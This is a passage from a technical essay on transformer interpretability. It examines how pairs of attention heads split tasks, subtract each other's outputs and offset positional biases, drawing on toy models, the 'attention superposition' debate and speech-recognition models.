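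Their most surprising result is that two heads with one dimension each still got every signal text right. A one-dimensional head writes a single number multiplied by a fixed list of logit effects. Anthropic gave an example in January 2024 of how much one number can encode. If $x$ is 1, 2 or 3, the logits $x$, $3x-3$ and $5x-8$ are highest for the first, second and third answer respectively. For $x=2$, they are 2, 3 and 2. Without the constants −3 and −8, the third answer would have the highest logit for every positive $x$.

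Without constants, a single one-dimensional head can favour at most two answers, one when its number is positive and one when it is negative. Two such heads can favour many more, because their numbers are the coordinates of a point in a plane. With reversed orderings, each of the ten pairs gives a different combination of attended tokens and can have its own point. If these points lie in different directions from the origin, the model can give each answer logit effects that point in the matching direction, so that the right answer has the highest logit. Reversed orderings could therefore solve the task even at this width, but the trained one-dimensional heads may not have used them, since split attention appeared in this range of widths.

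### Does the model show superposition?

Greenspan and Wynroe presented their model as an example of attention superposition. Chan objected in a comment that the task has a simpler solution, the single four-dimensional head described earlier. He also argued that spreading a computation over two heads does not by itself make it superposition.

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) uses "superposition" only for cases where features outnumber dimensions, so that no linear transformation can separate them all cleanly. Four signal tokens in a five-dimensional head do not meet this condition. A network can also distribute a computation for other reasons. Chan's example is a small network that approximates the product $xy$ from the squares of $x+y$ and $x-y$. Each neuron responds to both inputs and so seems to mix two concepts, even though the network has enough neurons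 for its two inputs.

The disagreement is partly about what to count as a feature. Greenspan and Wynroe's model needs more skip-trigrams than it has heads, so if each skip-trigram is a feature, the two heads represent more features than there are heads. Chan replied that almost any slightly complicated task would then count as superposition, and that skip-trigrams may be the wrong units for describing what an attention layer does. He describes each head in this model as representing about half a feature.

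He also tried to explain the opposite rankings. A five-dimensional head can apply only a matrix of rank five or less, which he thought would introduce errors, and two heads with opposite errors would cancel them out. This part of the comment is less convincing because the effects of four signal tokens on ten answers form a table with four rows. Its rank can't exceed four, so a five-dimensional head can represent it exactly.

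Much later, one of the two authors replied and conceded most of the criticism. This author called the post's use of "superposition" confused and agreed that distributed computation and interference are not enough for it. The author had worked out the single-head solution on paper before training any models. But the author defended the case of two one-dimensional heads as less trivial and said that it does rely on the attention hierarchy. The author also pointed out that two heads with four or more dimensions still learned reversed orderings, even though the simpler solution was available.

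It is unclear why training favoured reversed orderings, but possibly it did so because they give a larger lead for the same size of weights. If each of the two heads adds 1 to the logits it supports, the right answer leads by 1. In Chan's table for a single head, the effects are as large as 3, but after averaging, the right answer leads by only 0.5 when the two signal tokens differ. Training that penalizes large weights could therefore favour reversed orderings, though the penalty on the weights needed for sharp attention scores would count against them.

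Chan's objections concern the label and the need for two heads, and don't change the description of the learned algorithm. The label matters for attempts to remove superposition. *Gated Attention Blocks* describes a replacement layer that penalizes using several heads to carry information between the same two positions. Heads with reversed rankings mostly attend to different positions, so the penalty might not affect them. The method has not been tested on this kind of model.

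Greenspan and Wynroe did not vary how often the signal tokens occurred or how much each mattered, though these factors strongly affect superposition in other toy models. They studied one layer and an artificial task with exactly two signal tokens. They had first planned to look for shared work among the heads that complete sentences with a name in a language model, but found that task too complicated to start with. For larger models, they proposed searching for pairs of heads with similar QK circuits and opposite rankings, though they expected the pattern to be much less clean than in the toy model.

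### Another trained pair of heads

Opposite rankings are only one way to divide such a task. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) trained models on a simplified version of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Each text contains three names, such as "John Mary John", and the model must output the name that occurs once. These models also had one layer and no MLP or LayerNorm.

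A model with one eight-dimensional head gave each of the two names in the text a probability of about 50%. Two four-dimensional heads, with the same total number of parameters, solved the task perfectly. The first head attended to the first two names and raised both logits. The second mostly raised the right name's logit and lowered the wrong one's, so the wrong name's logit roughly cancelled when the two heads' outputs were added. Training covered all 60 possible texts, so the perfect score doesn't show whether the model would work on new names. Unlike in the pair task, training did not find a solution when one head had the whole width.

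Adhikari describes the second head as attending to the third name and to whichever of the first two is not repeated. In a one-layer model, this can be true only on average. The score for a name depends only on that name, its position and the final token, so changing the third name can't change the ratio between the weights on the first two. Competition for attention can still produce the average pattern. For example, if the head gives "John" 100 times the weight of "Mary" in any position, the name that occurs once gets 98% of the attention in "John Mary Mary". In "Mary John John", it gets 0.5%, and each "John" gets about 50%. Averaged over the two texts, the name that occurs once gets 49%, and the first mention of the repeated name gets 25%. The second head may therefore rank names too, and averaging its attention pattern over all the names would hide the ranking.

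## How can one head correct another by subtracting from its output?

The toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* has the opposite difficulty to the pair task, because the same earlier token must lead to different outputs depending on the current token. For example, 4 should follow "0 … 1", and 5 should follow "0 … 2". Similarly, "mind" should follow "keep … in", and "bay" should follow "keep … at".

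A head that attends only to the 0 can't distinguish the two cases, because its OV circuit receives only the 0 and raises the same logits whether the current token is 1 or 2. One-layer language models often make errors for this reason. If a single head raises the logit for "mind" after "keep … in" and for "bay" after "keep … at", it also raises the logit for "bay" after "keep … in". Anthropic calls skip-trigrams that conflict in this way OV-incoherent.

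Dividing the head's attention between the 0 and the current token doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the head gives each of them half of its attention. At full attention, the value of 0 would raise the logits of 4 and 5 by 10, and the value of 1 would lower the logit of 5 by 10. After "0 … 1", the logit of 4 is therefore +5 and the logit of 5 is 0, as they should be. If the text contains no 0, every token should be equally likely, so the current token should have no effect. But the 1 then gets all the attention instead of half, and it lowers the logit of 5 by 10.

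### The first interpretation

Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan trained small one-layer transformers on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. For each head, they diagrammed which tokens attend to which and how each attended token changes the logits. When there were more incompatible skip-trigrams than heads, the model spread each skip-trigram over at least two heads.

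They interpreted this as superposition, because a layer seemed to contain more attention circuits than heads. They warned that studying a single head alone could therefore be misleading. The diagrams soon became too complex to read as the number of skip-trigrams grew, and the researchers did not yet understand the algorithm.

### One head raises the answer and the other cancels it

Two months later, Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah explained a simpler model with two heads in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023). Its algorithm has three steps:

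1. Head 0 attends to the current token and raises the answer that would be right if the text contained a 0. It raises 4 when the current token is 1, and 5 when it is 2.
2. Head 1 attends to the 0 if there is one, and otherwise to the current token.
3. If head 1 attends to the 0, it writes nothing. If it attends to the current token, it writes the negative of head 0's output.

Suppose that each effect has a size of 5:

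| Text | Head 0 writes | Head 1 attends to | Head 1 writes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "0 … 1" | +5 on 4 | 0 | nothing | +5 on 4 |
| "7 … 1" | +5 on 4 | 1 | −5 on 4 | 0 |
| "0 … 2" | +5 on 5 | 0 | nothing | +5 on 5 |
| "7 … 2" | +5 on 5 | 2 | −5 on 5 | 0 |

With a vocabulary of 12 tokens, a logit of +5 gives the right answer 93% of the probability. When the heads' outputs cancel, every token gets 8.3%. This matches Anthropic's description, in which the model predicts the skip-trigram's answer if the 0 is present and gives a uniform distribution if it is not. Making both heads' effects larger brings the 93% closer to 100%, and the outputs still cancel when the 0 is absent. Anthropic says that two heads can model many of these skip-trigrams with zero loss, which presumably means zero loss above the unavoidable minimum, since no model can predict random tokens.

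Subtraction works here because it reverses the effect of competition for attention. If head 1 gives the current token a weight of $w$, the two heads together add $5 - 5w$ to the answer's logit. Adding a 0 to the text lowers $w$ from 1 to 0, so their contribution rises from 0 to 5. The added 0 weakens the current token's effect in head 1, and because that effect is negative, the answer's logit rises.

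Head 0's output depends only on the current token, so another part of the model could supply it. In a model that learns its embeddings, the current token's embedding can contribute to the logits directly. The embedding of "in" could raise the logit of "mind", and a single head could lower it unless "keep" came earlier. The toy models had trivial embeddings and unembeddings, which is probably why a head did this instead.

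### Why the interpretation changed

Contrary to the first interpretation, the two-head algorithm shows that having more skip-trigrams than heads doesn't mean there are too few heads. Two heads can handle a hundred skip-trigrams that begin with 0 as well as they can handle two, as long as the heads are wide enough to write all the different answers.

The number of heads needed depends more on the number of different starting tokens. The construction extends to several starting tokens, though Anthropic did not test this. One head raises every answer that could follow the current token. Each of the other heads is assigned one starting token and cancels that token's answers unless the token is present. Three starting tokens would then need four heads, regardless of how many skip-trigrams began with them.

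Anthropic was no longer sure that "attention head superposition" was the best description, at least in the strict sense of features as directions in activation space. If the layer's functions are "raise the answer that suits the current token" and "cancel it unless there is a 0", then there are two functions and two heads, so each head can perform one function. The model had seemed to have more functions than heads because the researchers were counting each skip-trigram as a separate function.

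But trained models don't follow this division cleanly. According to Anthropic, each head handles a different subset of the skip-trigrams. For example, head 0 could raise the answer when the current token is 1 and cancel it when the current token is 2, while head 1 did the reverse. This is possible because a head's attention scores depend on the current token. Neither head would then be the cancelling head in general, and an average over many texts could hide what both do. The warning about studying a single head alone therefore still applies, even if the model has no superposition.

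The correction also leaves the broader hypothesis open. A later update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for this research, reports "significant evidence of attention superposition" in real language models.

### When cancellation leaves a remainder

Two heads cancel exactly if they give the current token the same share of attention and their OV circuits have opposite effects on it. This share can be less than 100%. Suppose the text contains no 0, and both heads score the current token 5 points higher than each of ten other tokens. Each head then gives the current token 94% of its attention, and their effects of +4.7 and −4.7 still cancel.

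If head 0 gives the current token all of its attention and head 1 gives it only 94%, the cancellation leaves a remainder of +0.3, which raises the answer's probability from 8.3% to 11%. With a hundred other tokens, head 1's attention to the current token falls to 60%, and the remainder grows to +2.0, which raises the probability to about 40%. The cancellation can therefore fail in long texts even if it works well in short ones.

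An error can also occur when the 0 is present. If head 1 scores the 0 only 2 points above the current token, the current token keeps 12% of head 1's attention. Head 1 then subtracts 0.6 from an answer it should leave unchanged.

LayerNorm does not disturb an exact cancellation between two heads in the same layer, because both heads read the same rescaled stream and a sum of zero is still zero after the final rescaling. Heads in different layers read streams that have been rescaled by different amounts. If the stream's standard deviation grows by a quarter between the first head and the second, the second head subtracts 4 where it would have subtracted 5. Training can compensate by making the second head's weights larger, but the scale also varies from text to text, so the cancellation is likely to leave some remainder.

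If the subtraction leaves a remainder, the harm depends on the task. In the skip-trigram task, the right output without a 0 is a uniform distribution, so any remainder is an error. When only the highest logit matters, a rough cancellation can be enough.

### Finding the name that occurs once

Adhikari's task, in which the model completes "John Mary John" with "Mary", only requires "Mary" to have the highest logit. A simple solution uses subtraction. One head attends equally to the first two names and raises the logit of each by 5, and another attends to the third name and lowers its logit by 5. This leaves "Mary" at +5 and returns "John" to 0.

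A single head that treats all names alike can't do both parts. Its OV circuit has the same effect for "John" in every position, apart from a positional term that doesn't depend on the name. If it raises "John" at the first mention, it also raises "John" at the second.

The two-head model that got all 60 texts right resembles this solution. Adhikari compared each head's output at the final position with four directions: the embedding of the right name, that of the wrong name, their sum, and their difference (right minus wrong). The first head's output aligned best with the sum, and the second head's with the difference. The match was imperfect because the second head's output also lay partly along the right name and the sum.

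Suppose the first head adds exactly $a$ to both names, and the second adds exactly $b$ to the right name and subtracts exactly $b$ from the wrong one. The totals are $a+b$ and $a-b$. The wrong name's total is zero only if $a = b$, but the right name leads by $2b$ for any $a$. If $a = 5$ and $b = 3$, the totals are 8 and 2, so the right name leads by 6 even though the wrong name's total isn't zero.

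In this idealized version, the second head alone chooses between the two names. The first head separates both of them from the four names that are not in the text. This separation isn't necessary, because the second head already puts the right name above zero. The first head would add confidence without changing the answer. Removing the first head from the trained model would test this, but Adhikari does not report such an experiment.

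For each head, Adhikari also divided the sum of the OV matrix's eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values. The result is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive, which usually means that the head raises the tokens it attends to, and −1 if they are all negative. It was 1 for the first head and 0.55 for the second, which is consistent with the second head raising some tokens and lowering others. But a four-dimensional head has at most four non-zero eigenvalues, so the measure is coarse.

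The same measure for the QK matrices was −0.06 for the first head and −0.65 for the second, which Adhikari takes as a sign of stronger suppression in the second head. This evidence is weaker because an eigenvalue describes the score when query and key are the same vector, whereas the prediction depends on the scores between a fixed final token and the names.

A more direct test replaced every name's embedding with the average embedding of all names, so that only position could affect attention. The first head still attended almost equally to the first two names, and the second head attended mainly to the third name. This matches the simple solution, although with the real names the second head may also rank the names, as described earlier.

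Position matters because it allows the two heads to weight the same names differently. When Adhikari trained the model without position embeddings, its accuracy was only about 70%. Without them, any head that treats all names alike gives the repeated name twice as much attention as the other name, and adding or subtracting the outputs of such heads preserves this ratio. If the total effect is positive, the repeated name has the highest logit. If it is negative, names missing from the text have the highest logits. The model can therefore favor the other name only by treating some names differently from others, which may explain its limited accuracy.

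A two-layer model with one head per layer performed about as well as the two-head model, but not mainly by adding and subtracting. Adhikari removed the first layer's output separately from the second head's queries, values and keys. Accuracy dropped by about 100% for the queries, 93% for the values and 27% for the keys, so the first head's output affected both where the second head attended and what it copied. GPT-2 small, a pretrained language model, completes full sentences of this kind with a longer chain of heads.

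### Suppressing recent letters

The cancelling head in the skip-trigram model subtracts only when the 0 is missing. Subtraction was much less selective in a small model that learned to continue repeated letters. Each text was a random block of six letters repeated four times, such as "ABCDEFABCDEF…", so everything after the first block was predictable. The model had one layer with four heads and no MLP or LayerNorm. Its keys also contained information about the preceding letter, which let a single layer find repeated patterns.

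Two of the heads copy the letter about five places back. In a text that repeats every six letters, the letter five places back is the one that should come next. At the second C in "ABCDEFABC", for instance, that letter is D. The other two heads attend to roughly the last three letters, including the current one, and lower those letters' logits. The current letter's embedding also directly lowers that letter's logit.

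This suppression can correct imprecise copying. Suppose the copying heads give 60% of their attention to the D and 20% each to its neighbours, C and E, which raises D's score by 6 and the other two scores by 2. The suppressing heads can cancel C's increase, because C is a recent letter, but E's remains. The researcher who trained the model guessed that ruling out letters was worthwhile because there were four heads for only six possible letters, and that it would matter less in general-purpose models. However, trained language models also contain heads that suppress copying.

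This method suppresses recent letters even when one of them is right. In a repeated block such as "AABBCC", the letter after the first A is another A, which the model has learned to avoid. The researcher found this problem by examining the weights, then measured a loss of 2.31 on such texts, compared with 1.24 on random test texts. In a two-layer model with similar suppression, the loss rose from 1.40 on random texts to 2.31 on repeated blocks. These blocks follow the rules of the training data, but only about one random block in 17,600 consists of three doubled letters, so the failure hardly affects the average loss.

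The two models also behaved differently on texts that began with two different blocks, such as "XYZRSTABCDEF". The one-layer model had a loss of 0.73 when the text went on to repeat the second block and 0.99 when it repeated the first. The two-layer model had a loss of 6.42 when the text repeated the second block and 0.73 when it repeated the first. The one-layer model seems to copy mostly from the latest block and the two-layer model from the earliest. In training, all the blocks in a text were identical, so copying from either one gave the same prediction.

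## Can heads cancel each other's preference for certain positions?

A head that favours recent tokens gives "keep" more weight when it is two words back than when it is two hundred words back. If the task is only to detect whether "keep" occurs, this positional bias is an error. A second head could correct it by favouring earlier tokens, or by subtracting a similar preference. Both corrections are mathematically simple, but there is little evidence that trained models use them.

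### Separating position from content

Suppose the key at position $i$ is the sum of a part $P_i$ that depends only on the position and a part $E_i$ that depends only on the token $x_i$. The score is then also a sum of two parts, and the exponential in the softmax turns this sum into a product:

$$e^{s(n,i)} = e^{q_n \cdot P_i/\sqrt{d_h}} \; e^{q_n \cdot E_i/\sqrt{d_h}} = p_i\, f(x_i)$$

The head's attention to position $i$ is therefore

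$$A(n,i) = \frac{p_i\, f(x_i)}{\sum_{j \le n} p_j\, f(x_j)}$$

Both factors also depend on the query, and therefore on the current token. Dividing every $p_i$ by their total makes them sum to one without changing the fraction. These normalized values are the positional kernel. If every token is the same, the content factor $f$ cancels and the attention pattern equals the kernel.

The factorisation is exact in the first layer of a model that adds a position embedding to each token embedding and has no LayerNorm. With LayerNorm it is approximate, because LayerNorm divides each vector by a standard deviation that depends jointly on the token and its position.

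Some models put position directly into the scores. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) introduced ALiBi, which lowers each score by the distance times the head's fixed slope $m$. A token $d$ places back then has the position factor $p = e^{-md}$. The T5 models add a learned number to the score for each distance or range of distances. In both designs the position factor is exact in every layer. From the second layer on, however, the content part can also carry information about position, because earlier heads have written it into the residual stream.

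Rotary embeddings (RoPE), which many current language models use, rotate queries and keys by angles that grow with position. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this encoding multiplicative and the others additive. The effect of distance on a RoPE score depends on the query and the key, so a head could favour near positions for one token and distant positions for another. One can still compute a kernel for a typical key, or average over many texts as *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) does, but the result describes the head's usual behaviour and is not an exact factor.

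### Adding and subtracting mirrored kernels

The following pairs of heads are invented examples, not findings from trained models. The heads in the first pair have mirrored kernels and read a four-token text.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel of head 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Kernel of head 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Head 1 minus head 2 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

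If the content factor is 1 for every token and both heads have the same OV circuit, "keep" adds the same amount to the total wherever it appears, which lets the pair detect it at any position. A single head with a uniform kernel would do the same, so the pair is useful only if the model lacks such a head or also uses the two heads' outputs separately.

Two mirrored kernels cancel each other's preferences only if they add up to the same total at every position. If head 1's kernel halves at each step, with values 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, and head 2's is the reverse, the sum is 0.6 at both ends and 0.4 in the middle. Similarly, language models often use information from the middle of a long text less well than information from either end. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* attributes this to a bias towards early tokens coexisting with a bias towards late ones.

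In the second illustration, subtracting the mirrored kernels lets the two heads detect token order. Suppose head 1 writes +1 for B and −1 for A, and head 2 writes −1 for B and +1 for A. If each token occurs once, the total is 0.2 times the difference between B's position and A's position (B minus A). The total is +0.4 when A is at position 1 and B is at position 3, and −0.4 when they swap places.

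Head 1 could do this alone, since its kernel also rises towards the end, but its output would depend on how often each token occurs. In "A A A B", head 1 gives −0.1 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.4 = −0.2, which wrongly suggests that B comes first, while the pair gives +0.6. Subtracting the second kernel removes the constant 0.25 per position that both kernels share, which made head 1's output depend on token counts.

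### Subtracting two kernels that both favour recent tokens

ALiBi's kernels always decay with distance, so they can't form a mirrored pair, but the difference between two of them can still be useful. *Train Short, Test Long* uses slopes of 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256 in its models with eight heads. The third illustration shows the difference between the kernels with the two steepest slopes, before normalization.

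| Tokens back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e^{-d/4}$ | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| $e^{-d/2}$ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

The difference is zero at the current token and highest at $d = 4 \ln 2$, or about 2.8 tokens back. Neither head peaks there, since both attend most to the current token. Subtracting only half of the steeper kernel instead cancels part of the other head's recency bias. A token three places back then has 72% of the current token's weight, compared with 47% for the slope of 1/4 alone.

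With more heads, the combined weighting can take many more shapes. *Understanding the Expressive Power and Mechanisms of Transformer for Sequence Modeling* (2024) uses weighted sums of decaying exponentials, one per head, to approximate reading from chosen earlier positions. If all the weights were positive, the sum could only decay with distance, so at least one head needs a negative weight for the sum to peak at an earlier token. The proof uses a layer whose attention depends only on position, so it doesn't establish whether training would produce such weights, only that they are possible.

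### The softmax denominators

A real head divides by a total that depends on the text. Suppose that two heads with kernels $p$ and $q$ have the same content factor $f$, and that their OV circuits write the same thing with strengths $a$ and $-b$. Their joint effect for the token at position $i$ is proportional to

$$f(x_i)\left(\frac{a\,p_i}{D_1} - \frac{b\,q_i}{D_2}\right), \quad D_1 = \sum_j p_j f(x_j), \quad D_2 = \sum_j q_j f(x_j)$$

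The two terms cancel when $D_1/D_2 = a\,p_i/(b\,q_i)$. For a given query and position, the weights fix the right-hand side, while the left-hand side varies with the text. The denominators can change without disrupting the cancellation as long as their ratio stays the same. If the heads add their outputs instead, a stable ratio keeps the shape of the combined weighting constant.

The ALiBi pair needs unequal strengths for this reason. In a long text whose tokens all have the same content factor, the two unnormalized kernels sum to 4.52 and 2.54, so the head with the slope of 1/4 must write 1.78 times as strongly as the other for the two to cancel at the current token. Four tokens into the text, the ratio of the sums is only 1.30, so the same strengths leave the current token with a weight larger than the pair's peak in a long text.

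Content also changes the ratio. In the mirrored pair, suppose "keep" has a content factor of 11 and the other three tokens each have a factor of 1. With "keep" at position 1, the denominators are 2 and 5, and the two heads give it 0.55 and 0.88 of their attention, for a total of 1.43. With "keep" at position 2, the denominators are 3 and 4, and the shares are 0.73 and 0.83, for a total of 1.56. The total still depends on position, but the pair has removed most of the bias seen in head 1 alone, whose share varies between 0.55 and 0.88.

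Broad kernels make the denominators steadier because each one averages over many tokens. If the tokens' content factors vary independently with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of a denominator is $\sigma^2 \sum_j p_j^2$. The head effectively averages over $1/\sum_j p_j^2$ tokens, which is about 4 for the ALiBi slope of 1/2, 8 for 1/4 and 512 for 1/256. If the standard deviation of the content factor is half its mean, the denominators typically vary by 25%, 18% and 2%. Real words don't occur independently, but a topic word that appears evenly through a text raises both denominators and may leave their ratio almost unchanged.

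A head that gives most of its attention to the first token also has a steady denominator. If the first token receives 90%, doubling all the other terms in the denominator raises it by only 10%. But little of the head's output then comes from the tokens that matter.

Separate denominators also let two heads do things that one head can't. The hand-built pair in *Transformer Heads Looking for Order*, which finds the last 0 and the first 1, has extreme mirrored kernels. The paper proves that a one-layer transformer with a single head can't check order for strings of every length, even with an MLP after the head. As in the argument about the four strings, multiplying by a single head's denominator leaves only linear conditions on the digits, and no fixed number of these is enough for all lengths. With two heads, the conditions also contain products of digits, so the argument doesn't apply.

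### Which positions trained heads favour

Nobody seems to have measured two heads' kernels in a trained model and shown that their joint output depends less on position than either head's output alone. Most measurements describe one head or a whole layer, and they find more shared biases than opposite ones.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, three of the 12 heads have kernels that fall off within a few tokens, seven have slowly decaying kernels and two are close to uniform. None clearly favours distant tokens over near ones, so this layer has no mirrored pair. Six of the seven slowly decaying kernels are similar enough to treat as one, so those heads' outputs are easy to combine. Across the whole model, 69 of the 144 heads attend more on average to the previous token than to a token at any other distance.

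Later heads in the model share a preference for the first position. Each head's query includes a query bias, which doesn't depend on the text. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) compared this bias with the positional part of the keys in layers 4 to 11. The bias pointed strongly towards the first position's key and away from the others. Mirrored kernels can't cancel a preference that all the heads share. To cancel it, some heads would have to write the opposite of what other heads write about the same position.

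In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) define two ways a head in a model with RoPE can behave on a given text. A head acts positionally if shuffling the earlier tokens leaves the score at each position unchanged, and symbolically if the scores move with the tokens. In terms of the factorisation, a purely positional head has a constant $f$ and a purely symbolic head has a constant $p$. If both are constant, attention is even. They also prove an approximate version of this result for any head, in which the variance of its scores is at most its mean squared departure from positional behaviour plus its mean squared departure from symbolic behaviour.

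They then scored every head of a Gemma-2 model on texts that listed 256 people and their favourite colours, and ran similar analyses on four other models. RoPE rotates different parts of the query and key at different speeds. Symbolic heads relied on the slowest rotations, which change little with distance, and positional heads relied on moderately fast ones. Heads that relied on the fastest rotations scored high on both measures, but their attention was nearly even, so they had little positional bias for another head to correct. The scores describe the heads' attention patterns, not their outputs, so they can't show whether two outputs cancel. A follow-up, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026), trained models with one head per layer to reduce interactions within a layer, which rules out cancellation between heads in the same layer.

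### A recency bias in an induction head

In a two-layer attention-only model, one induction head favours recent tokens, and this bias affects the model's predictions. The post *'Recency bias' in an induction head* tested random texts in which a token A was followed first by B, later by C, and then appeared again at the end. An induction head should attend to both B and C. When both were far from the end, the model gave them about the same probability. When the second A was within four tokens of the end, C's probability rose clearly while B's barely changed. The head also attended more to C. On random texts without this pattern, its attention still rose towards the end, over as many as 48 tokens. If other heads corrected for this bias, they did so only partly, at least in these artificial texts.

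The rise persisted when the researcher removed the position embeddings and switched off seven of the eight first-layer heads. The post tentatively attributes it to the way averaging shortens vectors. A first-layer head that attends evenly writes the average of all the value vectors so far. If these are unrelated, an average of 50 is about a fifth as long as an average of two, so the length indicates the position. The shorter averages would favour late positions if the first-layer output lowers the induction head's scores on average, which the post doesn't test.

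The signal weakens with distance from the start. The average shrinks by 18% between the second and third tokens, but by only 1% between the 50th and 51st. This fits a result in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026), which studies attention without position encodings. In newly initialized models whose heads attend to the whole text, the recency signal in the residual stream blurs even at moderate lengths. When heads attend only to a fixed window of recent tokens, the signal's strength does not depend on the length of the text. If many heads get a bias from the same signal, their biases are likely to point the same way.

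### How previous-token heads find the previous token

A first-layer head can locate the previous token from the position embeddings alone. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* ran the same small model with only position embeddings. One head gave almost all its attention to the previous token. Another gave 59% to the token two back, 28% to the previous token and about 10% to the token three back. When the researcher restored the token embeddings and averaged over random texts, both patterns became less sharp. An exact factorisation would have left the differences between the average scores unchanged, so this loss of sharpness suggests that LayerNorm or a similar interaction matters in this model.

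These two heads could form a subtracting pair. If the previous-token head wrote the opposite of what the other head writes, at 28% of the other head's strength, their contributions from the previous token would cancel. The token two back would then have about 86% of the remaining weight. The post compares only where the heads attend, so it gives no evidence that they subtract in this way.

GPT-2 small's previous-token heads are in later layers and hardly use the original position embeddings. When a researcher gave each group of ten neighbouring positions the same embedding, the attention patterns of the main previous-token heads stayed nearly the same. These heads instead rely on positional information that earlier heads write into the residual stream. For the heads in layers 2 and 3, attention scores rise towards the end of the visible text, which on its own would favour the current token.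 But these heads also give low scores to tokens that match the current one, so the previous token gets the highest score. A head in layer 4 combines the signals from several such heads and attends to the previous token much more precisely.

This cancels positional bias, but within one head's scores rather than between two heads' outputs. It also shows a limit of the positional kernel. In a text that repeats one token, every position matches the current token, so the suppression would no longer single out the current position. A kernel measured on such a text could make a previous-token head look like one that attends to the current position.

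### Where positional work gathers

Gu and colleagues studied how models with different position encodings distribute positional work among their heads. They trained six-layer models on two artificial tasks. In one, the model had to give the distance between two trigger words, and in the other, it had to count trigger words regardless of their position. On the distance task, the model with RoPE reached 93% accuracy. Setting the output of one particular first-layer head to zero lowered accuracy by about 60%, while doing the same to any other single head had almost no effect. Performance also stayed close to its best when they applied RoPE to only one or two heads.

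This suggests that heads specialise rather than balance opposing heads, although removing heads one at a time can miss pairs that cancel each other. If a head only reduces noise in another's output, removing it may do little harm. Gu and colleagues found no dominant head in a model without position encodings, but that model had only 3.5% accuracy on the distance task, so there was little positional processing to locate. A hybrid design, in which part of each query and key uses RoPE and part does not, is a stronger comparison because it reached 88% and no single head was indispensable. Adding absolute position embeddings to the RoPE model also spread the processing more evenly across heads in the first layer, though a dominant head reappeared deeper in the network.

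The counting task is a better test of whether heads cancel positional biases, since position is irrelevant to the answer. ALiBi did worst among the encodings. Training can't remove its slopes, so a model using it would benefit most from combining heads to flatten their kernels. Its poor result suggests that training didn't find a good combination. The evidence is indirect, because counting also requires the model to recover a number from averages, and Gu and colleagues did not examine pairs of heads.

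Measuring a whole layer captures the combined effect of its heads, including any cancellation between them. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) found biases towards recent and early tokens in four language models. Each layer's profile stayed stable across texts and when the researchers scrambled the words, so the bias comes from the model rather than a particular text. If heads within these layers do cancel one another's biases, the cancellation is incomplete. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) also describes opposing biases, but across layers rather than between heads in the same layer. Relative position encodings favour nearby tokens, while the rule that a token can attend only to earlier ones gives the first tokens more influence with each layer.

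### Trained heads that subtract

Adhikari's two-head model of the name task is a small trained example of subtraction between heads that favour different positions. But position is useful information in this model, as it is in the invented example of a mirrored pair of heads that detects order.

Training can also cancel what all the heads have in common. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) studied heads that learn to predict a number from examples in the text. Early in training, their output weights came to sum to zero. If each head's attention is a uniform average plus a small deviation, the uniform averages cancel and only the deviations remain. Subtracting mirrored kernels similarly removes their common even part. Canceling the uniform averages doesn't remove a preference for certain positions, though.

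The closest evidence from pretrained language models comes from speech recognition. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (Fedorchenko and Alumäe, 2026) used versions of Llama, Gemma and Ministral with frozen weights. A small trained network turned each 100 milliseconds of sound into a vector that the language model processed like a token. Since a word spans several of these vectors, a head can easily put some of its attention on irrelevant ones.

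In each model, Fedorchenko and Alumäe found the head whose access to the speech mattered most, then the head in the same layer whose output pointed in the most nearly opposite direction. The two heads share keys and values, so they differ only in their queries and output projections. If the second head's output for a given value vector is $-\lambda$ times the first's, the pair acts like one head with the attention pattern $A_1 - \lambda A_2$. Attention that both heads give to the same irrelevant position then cancels.

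| | Llama | Gemma | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ | 0.78–0.82 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Attention on the previous word, first head alone | 52–57% | 74–76% | 78–80% |
| Attention on the previous word, pair | 64–67% | 80–81% | 80–81% |
| Word error rate, nothing blocked | 3.3–3.6% | 3.8–4.0% | 3.0–3.4% |
| Word error rate, first head blocked | 45–56% | 58–149% | 5.1–13.8% |
| Word error rate, both heads blocked | 3.8–7.2% | 15–39% | 3.3–4.2% |

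The attention percentages are shares of the positive attention to speech. Error rates can exceed 100% because the model can insert extra words. Blocking a head means preventing it from attending to the speech. In all three models, blocking only the first head did far more damage than blocking both, which is strong evidence that the second head's output offsets the first's. Blocking only the second head made no difference in Gemma and Ministral, so a test that blocked one head at a time would have missed its role in those two models.

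It is less certain that the pair works by subtracting one head's attention pattern from the other's. The two heads' effects for the same vector had a typical cosine between −0.66 and −0.79, so only about half of the second head's squared effect lies along the line of the first's. In Ministral, the pair's attention was barely sharper than the first head's. Fedorchenko and Alumäe also did not separate position from content, so the shared attention that cancels could come from similar positional kernels, similar responses to the sounds, or both.

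## How is one head's share of a joint result measured?

How important a head seems depends on the test, as with the opposing heads in Fedorchenko and Alumäe's speech models. Some methods measure a head's output during a normal run, while others change that output and rerun the model.

### Attention patterns

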